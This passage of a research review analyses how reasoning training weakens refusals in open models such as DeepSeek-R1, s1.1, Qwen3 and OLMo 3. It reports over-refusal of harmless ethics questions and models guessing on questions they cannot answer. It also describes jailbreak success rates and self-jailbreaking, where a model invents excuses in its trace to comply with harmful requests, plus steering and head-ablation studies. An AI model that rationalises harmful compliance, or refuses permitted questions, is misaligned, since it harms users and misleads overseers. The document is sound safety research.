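| Qwen, 7 billion | 63.6 | 0.3 | 5.8 | 57.8 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 53.4 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 38.7 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 57.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 26.8 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 49.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 23.6 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 44.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 13.1 |

Without a reasoning trace, five of the six models each gave an unsafe response to only one of 310 requests. Removing the trace also lowered unsafe rates on WildJailbreak's jailbreak prompts, from 33–51% to 1–11%.

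Part of the improvement comes from how responses were judged, since an empty trace contains nothing to flag. When Jiang and colleagues had Llama-Guard judge the trace and the answer separately, 22.4% of StrongReject responses from the R1 family combined an unsafe trace with a safe answer. But 36.5% had an unsafe answer, and removing the trace eliminated almost all of those too, so the trace must have influenced the models' answers.

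This suggests that the 70-billion-parameter Llama model kept its parent's refusals through distillation, but that they no longer worked reliably once it started reasoning. Jiang and colleagues did not publish the parent's StrongReject score, but the parent could hardly have improved on a rate of 0.3%.

The other five results are more surprising because those models started from base models, yet behaved safely when they answered directly. They probably learned this from the general examples in the distillation data. If so, they had more safe behaviour than their training history suggests, but it did not cover the thinking trace.

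Switching off thinking is still a poor remedy, because it gives up the ability that distillation was meant to teach. The two test sets also contained no ordinary requests, so they couldn't show whether the models had started refusing too much. Less thinking isn't always safer, since extended thinking lowered the unsafe rate too, by almost 32 points for the largest model. Jiang and colleagues suggested that the extra text gave a model more chances to reconsider a dangerous line of thought.

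### How test design changes the result

R1's published failure rates on HarmBench range from 30%, reported by Marjanović and colleagues, to 100%. DeepSeek's score of 35.0% corresponds to a failure rate of 65%, or 42% with the trace hidden. Zhang and colleagues cite a test of 50 HarmBench prompts by the University of Pennsylvania and Cisco's subsidiary Robust Intelligence, in which every attack on R1 succeeded. That test probably used disguised requests rather than plain ones, since its failure rate is so far above the others.

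The choice of requests explains some of this range. The six categories used by Marjanović and colleagues left out copyright, the area DeepSeek blamed for R1's poor score. In DeepSeek's version of the test, reproducing song lyrics counts as a failure in the same way as explaining how to make a weapon. DeepSeek's own questions include surrogacy and euthanasia under illegal medical practices, although some countries permit one or both. Air-Bench follows company policies as well as laws, which may help explain why even o3-mini gave unsafe answers to 29.9% of the benchmark's prompts.

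Whether the judge sees the trace matters about as much. In DeepSeek's HarmBench test, hiding the trace lowered R1's failure rate by 23 points. That is close to the 22.4% of responses in which Jiang and colleagues found an unsafe trace and a safe answer. Zhou and colleagues found a smaller difference for R1, ranging from about 3 points on Air-Bench and on attack techniques to 14 on jailbreaks. In one of their examples, the model was asked how to break into United Nations computer networks. It discussed phishing and ways to compromise a supplier in its trace, then declined to help in its answer. It is sensible to judge an open model on its trace as well as its answer, because anyone who runs the model can read both.

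Judges also disagree about the same text. Jiang and colleagues had people label 360 responses from six reasoning models, discarded the 88 that the labellers were unsure about, and compared four automatic judges with the remaining labels. Llama-Guard matched the labels 88.2% of the time, the HarmBench classifier 80.9%, OpenAI's moderation service 80.5%, and a simple search for refusal phrases 70.2%. All four would probably have done worse on the discarded cases. DeepSeek also found HarmBench's original judge, a model built on Llama 2, unreliable and replaced it with GPT-4o.

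The threshold for counting a reply as harmful affects the results even when the judge applies it accurately. Zhou and colleagues failed any reply that contained useful information, so one sentence could make a mostly cautious answer fail. On the Chinese benchmark, about 38% of the distilled models' replies were classed as neither refusals nor harmful, and a stricter threshold could have moved some of them into the harmful group.

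Different jailbreak tests can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Zhou and colleagues found R1 more resistant than V3, with attacks succeeding 73.9% of the time against R1 and 84.6% against V3. DeepSeek combined its own questions with a collection of 2,232 jailbreak templates and found the opposite, with success rates of 85.9% for R1 without risk control and 36.4% for V3. When Marjanović and colleagues had R1 write the jailbreaks, the rates were 72.5% for R1 and 66.0% for V3. Each figure depends on the jailbreaks used, so none is a general measure of resistance.

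A model's response to the same request can change from one attempt to the next. On a 60-request subset of StrongReject, the distilled Llama model with 70 billion parameters responded safely 60.0% of the time, but it responded safely on all five attempts for only 33.3% of the requests. The second figure is more relevant when a user can retry a request. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, lowered safety further in the two smaller models Jiang and colleagues tested.

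### Later open models

Developers have replaced the January 2025 models, and the versions released later that year differ sharply from one another. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), by the FlagEval team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University, tested many of these later versions on 120 newly written harmful requests, 20 in each of the six HarmBench categories that Marjanović and colleagues had used. Because the requests were new, developers were less likely to have trained on them. The team scored the responses with StrongReject's grading method and tried new variants of known jailbreaks.

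The table gives the percentage of harmful requests and jailbreaks that succeeded. Rows marked "one model" compare the same model with thinking off and on. The other rows compare separate chat and reasoning models.

| Models | Harmful requests, without thinking | Harmful requests, with thinking | Jailbreaks, without thinking | Jailbreaks, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3-0324 and R1-0528 | 30.8 | 30.0 | 66.7 | 39.6 |
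| DeepSeek V3.1 (one model) | 28.3 | 26.7 | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-235B (one model) | 12.5 | 30.0 | 56.2 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 versions | 10.0 | 9.2 | 12.5 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 10.0 | 5.8 | 28.1 | 4.2 |

The updated versions of DeepSeek's chat model, V3, and its reasoning model, R1, both still answered nearly a third of plain harmful requests, so the earlier gap between them had disappeared. The requests and the judge differed from those in the earlier tests, so this rate alone doesn't show whether R1 had improved. On jailbreaks, the updated R1 was considerably safer than the updated V3.

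The first Qwen3 model gives the clearest evidence that thinking still weakened safety in models after the R1 family. With the same weights, turning on thinking raised the number of harmful requests that succeeded from 15 to 36 out of 120, too large a change to attribute to chance. Alibaba's July versions no longer showed this gap, with 12 successes for the chat model and 11 for the reasoning model. Alibaba had by then split the two modes into separate models, and the test cannot show which change in their training removed the gap.

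DeepSeek-R1 did not reliably refuse requests it recognized as sensitive. According to an automatic analysis in *FlagEval Findings Report*, its reasoning traces showed awareness in every case that the request was controversial, yet 31.9% of its answers contained enough detail to help with a harmful activity.

The team warned that open reasoning models may be more vulnerable than closed ones, but its results support this only in part. Harmful requests succeeded 1.7% to 2.5% of the time on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, depending on its reasoning setting, and no jailbreak worked on it. Closed models had the two highest success rates for harmful requests, 50.0% for xAI's Grok 3 mini and 32.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate was 18.3% with thinking off, so the pattern seen in the first Qwen3 model also appeared in a closed model.

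## Whether reinforcement learning or imitation causes the loss

Most of the losses described so far appeared in models that learned to reason by imitating another model's solutions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model learns from its own attempts, which might avoid these losses. In the best direct comparison, which applied both methods to the same instruction-tuned model, RLVR raised the harmful-answer rate much less than imitation did, but still raised it. The comparison didn't control for how much reasoning the model learned from each method.

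### Why RLVR might leave refusals alone

Cho and colleagues argue that RLVR preserves safety, and they support this with a proof and an experiment. The proof assumes that every response follows one of a limited number of paths, such as refusing or complying. On a prompt x, each path r has a fixed probability of passing the check, g(r), and a fixed probability of being safe, s(r). The model that maximizes the RLVR objective then chooses paths with probability

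$$p^{*}(r \mid x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(r \mid x)\; e^{\,g(r)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Here p_ref is the reference model's probability for the path, β is the strength of the KL penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each path's original probability by a factor that grows with the path's success. If refusing and complying pass the check equally often, both get the same factor and the refusal rate stays the same. A check on arithmetic gives harmful answers no advantage over refusals, so by this argument training on it should not make the model refuse less.

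When safety and success are related, the refusal rate can change. Writing w(r) for the factor e^{g(r)/β}, the change in average safety is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]}.$$

The covariance is negative when less safe paths tend to earn more reward. The change equals this expression, though Cho and colleagues present it as an upper limit on the size of the change. The optimal model's average safety is E_ref[sw]/E_ref[w], and subtracting E_ref[s] leaves the covariance term.

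Suppose the reference model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1, and β is 0.5. If refusal and compliance receive the same reward, the refusal probability stays at 0.9. If only compliance receives the reward of 1, as might happen when the task is to write a program that breaks into a test server, the weight of compliance is multiplied by e^(1/0.5) = e², or about 7.39, and rises from 0.1 to 0.74. The weight of refusal stays at 0.9, so the refusal probability falls to 0.9/1.64, or about 0.55.

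Cho and colleagues also give a worst-case limit that doesn't require knowing the covariance. The change in safety can be no larger than the square root of the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2 = \sum_r p_{\mathrm{ref}}(r)\left(\frac{p^*(r)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(r)} - 1\right)^2.$$

In the example, χ² is about 1.37, so the limit is about 1.17. The refusal rate fell by 0.35, but this limit would allow any fall, because no probability can change by more than 1.

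The example also uses a much stronger penalty than real training does. Cho and colleagues set β to 0.001 or less. At 0.001, if complying passed the check one percentage point more often than refusing, the optimal model would refuse only 0.04% of the time. Real training stops long before this optimum, and Cho and colleagues deliberately stopped theirs early. The strength of the penalty was probably not what protected refusals in their experiment.

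A more serious limitation is that the objective covers only the training prompts. If these are all mathematics problems, the formula for the optimal model does not describe how it responds to harmful requests, even though training changes the weights it uses to answer them. The proof therefore shows that a mathematics reward gives the model no direct incentive to comply with harmful requests, but it does not show that the model will keep refusing them.

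A correctness reward gives a model a direct incentive to attempt questions it can't answer, because saying "I don't know" never passes the check. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted factual questions for which a model gave no extractable answer. The count was 2,492 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 63 for a reasoning model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning, but it was also only 76 for the distilled R1 model, which had no reinforcement learning of its own. On the questions that all three models attempted, each was about 17% accurate, so greater knowledge doesn't explain why the reasoning models attempted more. Tu and colleagues conclude that such side effects are neither inevitable nor unique to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Admitting ignorance is a different behaviour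 from refusing a harmful request, and their count doesn't show whether harmful-request refusals changed.

### RLVR and imitation from the same starting model

Cho and colleagues compared six models trained with RLVR and two trained by imitation against the models they started from, using 1,418 harmful prompts from five test sets. The average harmful-answer rate fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 points after imitation. They concluded that RLVR can improve reasoning without the usual loss of safety.

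The average fall after RLVR comes entirely from two models that began as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives harmful-answer rates on BeaverTails, the largest of the five sets, with 1,000 prompts. The last column gives the average change over all five sets, weighted by set size and calculated from Cho and colleagues' published rates.

| Starting model | Further training | BeaverTails before (%) | BeaverTails after (%) | Change over all prompts (points) |
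|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6 | 38.0 | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6 | 52.6 | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | RLVR, mathematics | 26.1 | 28.2 | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.3 | 14.9 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.3 | 17.1 | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.9 | 15.7 | +4.0 |
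| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (OpenThinker) | 9.9 | 27.5 | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (s1.1) | 9.9 | 50.3 | +34.3 |

The mathematics model became less harmful when trained with either GRPO or REINFORCE++, an alternative to GRPO, although it received no reward for refusing. It rarely refused before this training, so these two runs are weak evidence about whether RLVR preserves refusals.

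Only the three RLVR runs that began from instruction-tuned models test that directly, and their average harmful-answer rate rose by 2.3 points. The rate for the code run hardly changed, and the BeaverTails increase for the smaller mathematics model could be due to chance. The increase for the 32-billion-parameter model, from 9.9% to 15.7%, is too large to be due to chance, given standard errors of about one point. Its average severity score on BeaverTails also rose, from 1.09 to 1.35 on a scale from 0 to 4.

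Cho and colleagues missed the increase in harm in the 32-billion-parameter model because they pooled all the RLVR runs and tested whether harm had increased on average. Two large decreases outweighed the smaller increases. Their conclusion that RLVR maintains safety is therefore too strong for the 32-billion-parameter model, which had refused harmful requests most often before RLVR.

Still, RLVR damaged that model far less than imitation did. RLVR added 5.8 points on BeaverTails, compared with 17.6 for OpenThinker and 40.4 for s1.1. The gap between the two imitation models is larger than the gap between OpenThinker and RLVR, so the choice of examples also matters a great deal.

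The runs also differed in more than the method. Cho and colleagues trained on mathematics problems with early stopping, and say this maintained or modestly improved reasoning. The s1.1 model learned to write long thinking traces in the style of DeepSeek-R1, which is a much larger change in behaviour. A fair comparison would require training both models on the same questions until they solved the same share of new problems, then measuring refusals.

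The test prompts may also have affected the results. Cho and colleagues left out the usual chat formatting and began each model's reply with "Let's think step by step". An instruction-tuned model that learned to refuse in a normal chat may refuse less often when its reply begins this way. The researchers used the same prompt before and after training, so the comparison remains useful, but the measured rates may not match those in ordinary use.

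### Training on a model's own attempts

RLVR probably has a smaller effect partly because the model trains on text it already tends to write, which is called on-policy training. Imitation usually uses text from another source, and the model may have to change much more to reproduce it.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, ran something close to the fair comparison described above, though not for refusals. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with the same prompts for both methods. The reinforcement learning rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. For each method they trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared models that had reached similar performance on the new task. The models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their performance on older tasks, while the imitation models lost much of theirs,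 most sharply after mathematics training.

The explanation starts from the fact that most tasks have many correct responses. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly by method A 40% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. If it learns only from its correct attempts, it will use A 80% of the time and B 20%. If it imitates a teacher who always uses B, it will also become perfectly accurate, but it will move much further from its original behaviour. The KL divergence from the original model is 2.30 after imitation, compared with 0.69 after learning from its own correct attempts.

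Shenfeld and colleagues proved that keeping only the correct attempts gives the fully accurate distribution closest to the original in KL divergence. They also proved that, under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the nearest fully accurate distribution the model can represent. Similarly, as β shrinks towards zero, Cho and colleagues' formula removes the paths that fail and keeps the original proportions among those that always pass. A model trained with reinforcement learning may therefore stay close to its starting point even without the KL penalty, which many developers now omit.

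Lambert explains the contrast by the direction of the KL divergence. Imitation trains the model on a fixed set of examples and penalizes it heavily for giving any of them a low probability, so the model must spread its probability widely enough to cover them all. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own responses, so the model can concentrate on good responses it already gives.

To find out which feature of reinforcement learning matters, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions. GRPO and a simpler method both trained the model on its own attempts, but GRPO also made wrong attempts less likely, while the simpler method used only correct ones. The other two methods used outside examples, and one of them included wrong answers to avoid. Training on the model's own attempts caused less forgetting with both methods, which suggests that learning from mistakes,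 the cause another group had proposed, does not explain the difference. The result also casts doubt on Cho and colleagues' view that the verifiable reward protects safety, and the source of the training text may matter more.

If so, imitation should also cause little forgetting when its examples are close to what the model would write anyway. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by training a small image classifier to tell odd digits from even ones and measuring how much it forgot about recognizing clothes. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so they could calculate the set of correct labels closest to the classifier's original behaviour. Imitating those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, imitating a model trained with reinforcement learning preserved older skills about as well as reinforcement learning itself.

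*Retaining by Doing* (2025) confirmed two of these results in language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than imitation, and imitating text from a model trained with reinforcement learning also reduced forgetting.

The two papers differ on how well distance from the original model predicts forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this distance as the KL divergence on prompts from the new task, and found that it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the image classifier and 71% in language models. Lambert cites only the 96% figure. *Retaining by Doing* found a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, or about 27% of the variation, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. A developer could use divergence as an early warning, but would still need to test the model.

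None of Shenfeld and colleagues' tests measured refusals. Their language-model tests covered common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, formatting instructions and programming. Refusals might behave differently, because a model can keep the knowledge needed to recognize a dangerous request and still answer it. Reinforcement learning also doesn't guarantee safe reasoning. Self-jailbreaking, in which a model talks itself into complying with a harmful request in its thinking trace, occurs even in models trained only with reinforcement learning. Adding a refusal test to Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment would show more directly than Cho and colleagues' comparison whether reinforcement learning or imitation causes the loss.

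### Regressions after all three kinds of training

Kini and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion about reinforcement learning. Their audit compared instruction-tuned models with three groups of reasoning models, which they label supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation. They found regressions in all three groups.

In the toxicity test, models continued about 1,200 offensive pieces of text, and Perspective, an automatic toxicity rater, scored the continuations. The average score was 17.7% for the instruction-tuned models, 20.3% after distillation, 31.4% after reinforcement learning and 41.9% after supervised fine-tuning. When told not to produce toxic content, the supervised fine-tuned models still averaged 40.9%, while the reinforcement learning models averaged 20.9%.

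Comparing each reasoning model with the baseline that Kini and colleagues list for it changes the order of these averages, which otherwise seem to support Cho and colleagues' view that imitation does more damage than reinforcement learning. The order changes because 17.7% is the average of five instruction-tuned models whose scores range from 8.1% to 32.6%, and the three groups have different baselines among those five.

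| Group | Average toxicity of listed baselines (%) | Average toxicity of reasoning models (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.0 | 41.9 | +18.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 9.7 | 31.4 | +21.7 |
| Distillation | 20.0 | 20.3 | +0.3 |

Even this table doesn't show that reinforcement learning is worse, because the listed baselines are often not the starting models. DeepScaleR, one of the three models in the reinforcement learning group, is a further-trained version of the smallest distilled R1 model, but its listed baseline is Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. DeepScaleR's toxicity was 23.6% and the distilled model's was 23.3%, so the reinforcement learning stage may have added almost no toxicity. Qwen3-4B, another model in that group, is older than the instruction-tuned model used as its baseline.

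The distinction between supervised fine-tuning and distillation is also misleading. All three models in the supervised fine-tuning group are versions of s1.1, which were trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, as the distilled models were, but with different starting models and far fewer examples. Toxicity fell in two of the four distilled models, from 32.6% to 15.7% at 7 billion parameters and from 27.4% to 22.4% at 14 billion. The effect of imitation evidently depends on the starting model and what it imitates.

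The order changes again on other tests. For example, with ordinary instructions, models in the reinforcement learning group gave stereotyped responses 14.4% of the time, compared with 4.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.9% for the instruction-tuned models. The most relevant test used harmful requests, but Kini and colleagues compared only distilled models with their baselines on it. The reported fall in safety from 80% to 20% therefore does not show how reinforcement learning affects safety.

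### Refusals and drift in the audit

Some responses counted as refusals in this audit may not be refusals. In one test, models judged whether everyday actions were "wrong" or "not wrong". Kini and colleagues report that refusals on these harmless questions rose from 0.5% in the instruction-tuned models to 82.7% after supervised fine-tuning, which they interpret as severe over-refusal. The smallest s1.1 model had a refusal rate of 100%, and its accuracy is listed as "nan", which usually means that a calculation had no valid data.

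A model can produce that result by writing a long answer that never ends in the required words. The test description defines accuracy and two error rates but gives no rule for separating refusals from answers in the wrong format. When the prompt included five worked examples, the refusal rate of the smallest s1.1 model fell from 100% to zero, which suggests that its earlier responses were in the wrong format. The two larger s1.1 models kept high rates even with examples, so format may not explain all of the increase. Until someone reads the responses, these rates are weak evidence about refusal in either direction.

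Kini and colleagues propose that the regressions come from behavioural drift. They measure drift as the KL divergence of the reasoning model, P, from its instruction-tuned baseline, Q, averaged over test prompts where a developer would worry about harm. Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on prompts from the new task, with the two models in the opposite order.

For models with 1.5 billion parameters, the drift on ordinary ethics prompts was 19 for DeepScaleR, 27 for the distilled R1 model and 410 for s1.1. On toxicity prompts, the values were 346, 357 and 474. The model with the largest drift, s1.1, also had the highest toxicity of the three.

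But drift of this kind depends heavily on the length of the response. If z is the thinking trace and y is the final answer, the total divides into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(z,y)\,\|\,Q(z,y)\big) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(z)\,\|\,Q(z)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y \mid z)\,\|\,Q(y \mid z)\big)\Big].$$

The first part measures the change in the trace, and the second measures the change in the answer for a fixed trace. An average difference of 0.4 per token adds up to 400 over a trace of 1,000 tokens, even if the answers stay identical. A large value may mean only that the model has learned to write traces its baseline would never write, which is the purpose of reasoning training.

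Drift also measures only the size of a change, not whether it made the model more or less safe. Ordinary instruction tuning, which usually includes safety training, moved the same small Qwen model by 9 to 23 on these two kinds of prompt. Kini and colleagues describe their analysis as diagnostic rather than causal, which is fair. A developer could use a high value to decide which prompts to test more carefully, but that value doesn't show that the model has become less safe.

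### Safety across the OLMo 3 training stages

The OLMo 3 models allow a closer look because their developers released versions from each stage of training. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested twelve versions with 7 billion parameters. Two branches, Instruct for chat and Think for reasoning, start from the same base model, and each goes through imitation, preference training and reinforcement learning. The other five versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

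Latif and colleagues used two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, with one response to each request. A Claude model judged whether each final answer was unsafe, and the table gives the percentage that were.

| Version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after imitation | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after imitation | 8.9 | 13.8 |
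| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 |

Imitation made both OLMo 3 branches much safer, although it was the stage that reduced safety the most in s1.1. The results differ because OLMo 3 began this stage as a base model and its developers included safety data in the reasoning recipe.

Preference training then raised the unsafe rate in both branches. Reinforcement learning lowered it on SORRY-Bench, but the finished Instruct model remained less safe than the version trained only by imitation. On AILuminate, its unsafe rate was about twice as high. So the chat branch also lost some safety after its first stage, even though it did not become a reasoning model. Developers who test only at the start and end of post-training would miss that the loss began in preference training.

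Among the five versions trained with reinforcement learning alone, the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench varied widely with the training task. It was 39.0% for the base model, 35.1% after mathematics training, 25.7% after code, 10.3% after training on formatting and other checkable instructions, and 55.7% after training on general requests. A reward for answering general requests well may favour compliance, while a mathematics reward doesn't. That would fit Cho and colleagues' covariance argument, although the experiment wasn't designed to test it. It is less clear why training on checkable instructions made the model safer.

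The finished OLMo 3 Think model gave more unsafe answers than the finished Instruct model, by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate, both statistically significant differences. Latif and colleagues warn against attributing them to reasoning training, because the two branches differed in data and objectives. The gap may also come partly from the model thinking before it answers, rather than from training that damaged its refusals. When they switched thinking on in four small Qwen3 models without changing the weights, the unsafe rate rose by 1.7 to 9.1 points, a range that includes both OLMo 3 gaps.

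## What changes inside the model when refusals fail

Harmful-answer rates show that refusals fail after reasoning training, but not why. Later training may have overwritten the refusal behavior, which is ordinary forgetting. Or the model may still form an internal signal to refuse, but some part of the network suppresses it before the answer begins. Or the model may rationalize, writing reasons to comply in its thinking trace and then following them. Researchers have tested these explanations by reading and altering a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token.

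### Self-jailbreaking

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the 313 harmful requests in StrongReject. The reasoning models gave harmful answers 60% to 95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the models Yong and Bach treated as their starting points.

Many of the harmful answers followed a reasoning trace in which the model made up an excuse for complying. When asked for a strategy to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, s1.1-7B reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing defences, though nothing in the request indicated this. In other traces, the model treated a request as fiction, research or a hypothetical question, or speculated about a legal exception. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking because the excuses resemble the ones people use to get around refusals. The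 models apparently did not copy these excuses from training data, since typical phrases such as "maybe the user" did not appear in the data used to train s1.1.

The models still recognized harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to label requests as safe or unsafe, the models chose "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. But every request in that test was harmful, so a model that always chose "unsafe" would have scored 100%. The traces are better evidence, and they show that in more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model had correctly noted that the request was harmful or illegal.

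Some features of the test probably raised the harmful-answer rates. Yong and Bach fixed the thinking at 500 tokens. Jiang and colleagues had found that much longer thinking made the distilled R1 models safer, so some models may have had to answer before further reasoning could change their answers. The scoring also counted a mostly unhelpful answer as harmful if it contained one useful detail.

Self-jailbreaking also explains only some of the harmful answers. Depending on the model, 20% to 60% of them followed a reasoning trace with at least one self-jailbreaking sentence, according to a GPT-5 judge that agreed well with human labels.

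### The models trained only with reinforcement learning

Yong and Bach list two of the nine models, Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning and UniReason, as trained only with reinforcement learning. Because of the models this training started from, the two cases don't support the conclusion that reinforcement learning can cause self-jailbreaking without any imitation.

Nvidia trained Nemotron from the smallest distilled R1 model, as Yong and Bach acknowledge in a footnote. That model had already learned to reason by imitation and did badly on StrongReject, so Nemotron could have inherited the behaviour. Yong and Bach say the distilled model came from an instruction-tuned Qwen model, but DeepSeek made it from a base model, so Nemotron may never have had ordinary chat refusals to lose.

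Yong and Bach say only that UniReason was trained from the 14-billion-parameter "Qwen3", without specifying which version. If it was the base version, the model had few learned refusals before its reasoning training. A rise in harmful answers could be attributed to reinforcement learning only if training began from the version that Alibaba had already taught to refuse. The claim that reinforcement learning alone produces self-jailbreaking therefore depends on one model whose starting version is uncertain.

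The clearest before-and-after comparison is for the s1.1 models, which started from instruction-tuned Qwen models and learned to reason by imitation. Yong and Bach used the 7-billion-parameter version for most of their work on activations.

### Measuring compliance and perceived harmfulness

A direction is a pattern of change in the activations that accompanies some difference in behaviour. To find one for compliance, Yong and Bach gave a model 100 safety-related questions, such as how to kill a Python process, under pairs of opposite instructions. One instruction in each pair told the model always to help, and the other told it always to decline. They kept only the responses that followed the instruction, averaged the activations over each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

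$$v_\ell = \bar{h}_\ell^{\,+} - \bar{h}_\ell^{\,-}.$$

Here $\bar{h}_\ell^{\,+}$ and $\bar{h}_\ell^{\,-}$ are the average activations at layer ℓ for the helpful responses and the refusals, respectively. They found a direction for perceived harmfulness the same way, by telling the model to label every request unsafe or every request safe. They took both directions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the parent of s1.1-7B, because it followed these instructions more reliably.

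The score for an activation $h_\ell$ measures how far it points along a direction:

$$\text{score}_\ell = \frac{\langle h_\ell, v_\ell \rangle}{\lVert V \rVert},$$

where V joins the directions from all layers into one long vector, so that scores from different layers are comparable.

The directions for compliance and perceived harmfulness are almost independent, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation). They also have different effects. Yong and Bach asked a reasoning model to classify a harmful request. The model said it could not assist when they pushed its activations away from compliance, but called the request safe when they pushed them away from perceived harmfulness.

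At the last token of a harmful request, the compliance score was strongly negative in the Qwen parent and strongly positive in s1.1-7B. Reasoning training had thus made the model more inclined to comply before it wrote any excuse for doing so. The perceived-harmfulness score at this point is harder to interpret, because its sign depended on whether the researchers built the direction from response tokens or prompt tokens. With either direction, the score showed a similar drop when the model wrote self-jailbreaking sentences.

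To isolate the effect of a single sentence, Yong and Bach stopped s1.1-7B in 102 hand-checked cases where it had written a self-jailbreaking sentence. They kept everything before that sentence the same and had the model rewrite it until the judge no longer classed it as self-jailbreaking. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. The replacements lowered compliance by 0.2 and raised perceived harmfulness by 0.1. All six kinds of excuse raised compliance and lowered perceived harmfulness, and hypothetical scenarios raised compliance the most.

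This is good evidence that the sentences change the model's internal state, but the experiment did not measure whether the final answers changed too. Yong and Bach tested that by steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model writes:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha_\ell v_\ell.$$

Without steering, about 90% of the answers outlined how to carry out the request. Steering the model towards perceived harmfulness just after the self-jailbreaking sentence made it refuse more often, and more so with stronger steering. Steering it away from compliance also increased refusals. All the requests were harmful, so these results don't show whether the same steering would make the model refuse harmless ones.

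Yong and Bach found that adding s1.1-7B's excuses to the original requests could also get past the refusals of models without reasoning training, including its Qwen parent and models from other families. But an excuse does not always lead to a harmful answer. After they retrained s1.1-7B with some safety examples in its data, about 37% of its safe responses still had self-jailbreaking in the reasoning trace. The retrained model had a lower compliance score, so whether it followed an excuse probably depended on how inclined it already was to comply.

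### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked for a refusal signal throughout the trace. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the activation h at one token and estimates the probability of a refusal:

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h) = \sigma(W^{\top} h + b).$$

The function σ converts any number into a probability, and training determines the weights W and the constant b. The training examples were refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones. The probe was more than 95% accurate on new examples of the same kind.

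In reasoning models that did poorly on safety tests, the refusal score rose as the model worked through a harmful request, then levelled off at about the same height as in safer models of the same family. It dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning trace. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Safer models, including Qwen3's thinking version, had little or no drop. Cutting the trace short made the drop smaller and refusals more common, in line with Jiang and colleagues' finding that distilled models were far safer without a trace.

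The closing tokens are the same in every response, so the difference must come from information that attention heads bring forward from earlier text. Each layer has many heads, and each head copies certain information from earlier tokens to the current one. Yin and colleagues fed the probe the output of one head at a time at the closing tokens. Most heads had little effect on the refusal score, but a small number, mainly in the deeper layers, lowered it strongly.

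Yin and colleagues then switched off the heads that lowered the score most. Removing about 3% of heads brought the harmful-answer rate below 10% without further training. For comparison, the two distilled R1 models in their later training experiment started at about 32% on one set of plain harmful requests. The researchers warned that removing heads is not a practical fix, because a head may serve several purposes, other parts of the network can compensate for its removal, and removing too many can make the output collapse.

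What the refusal score measures is less certain than the effect of removing heads. In the probe's training set, all the refusals were to harmful requests and all the ordinary answers were to harmless ones, so the probe may have learned to detect harmful requests rather than an intention to refuse. It was also trained only on activations at the final token, where its low score correctly predicts that an unsafe model will comply. The high score earlier in the trace comes from positions outside the training data. It could mean only that the model has recognized the danger, which Yong and Bach had already shown by other means.

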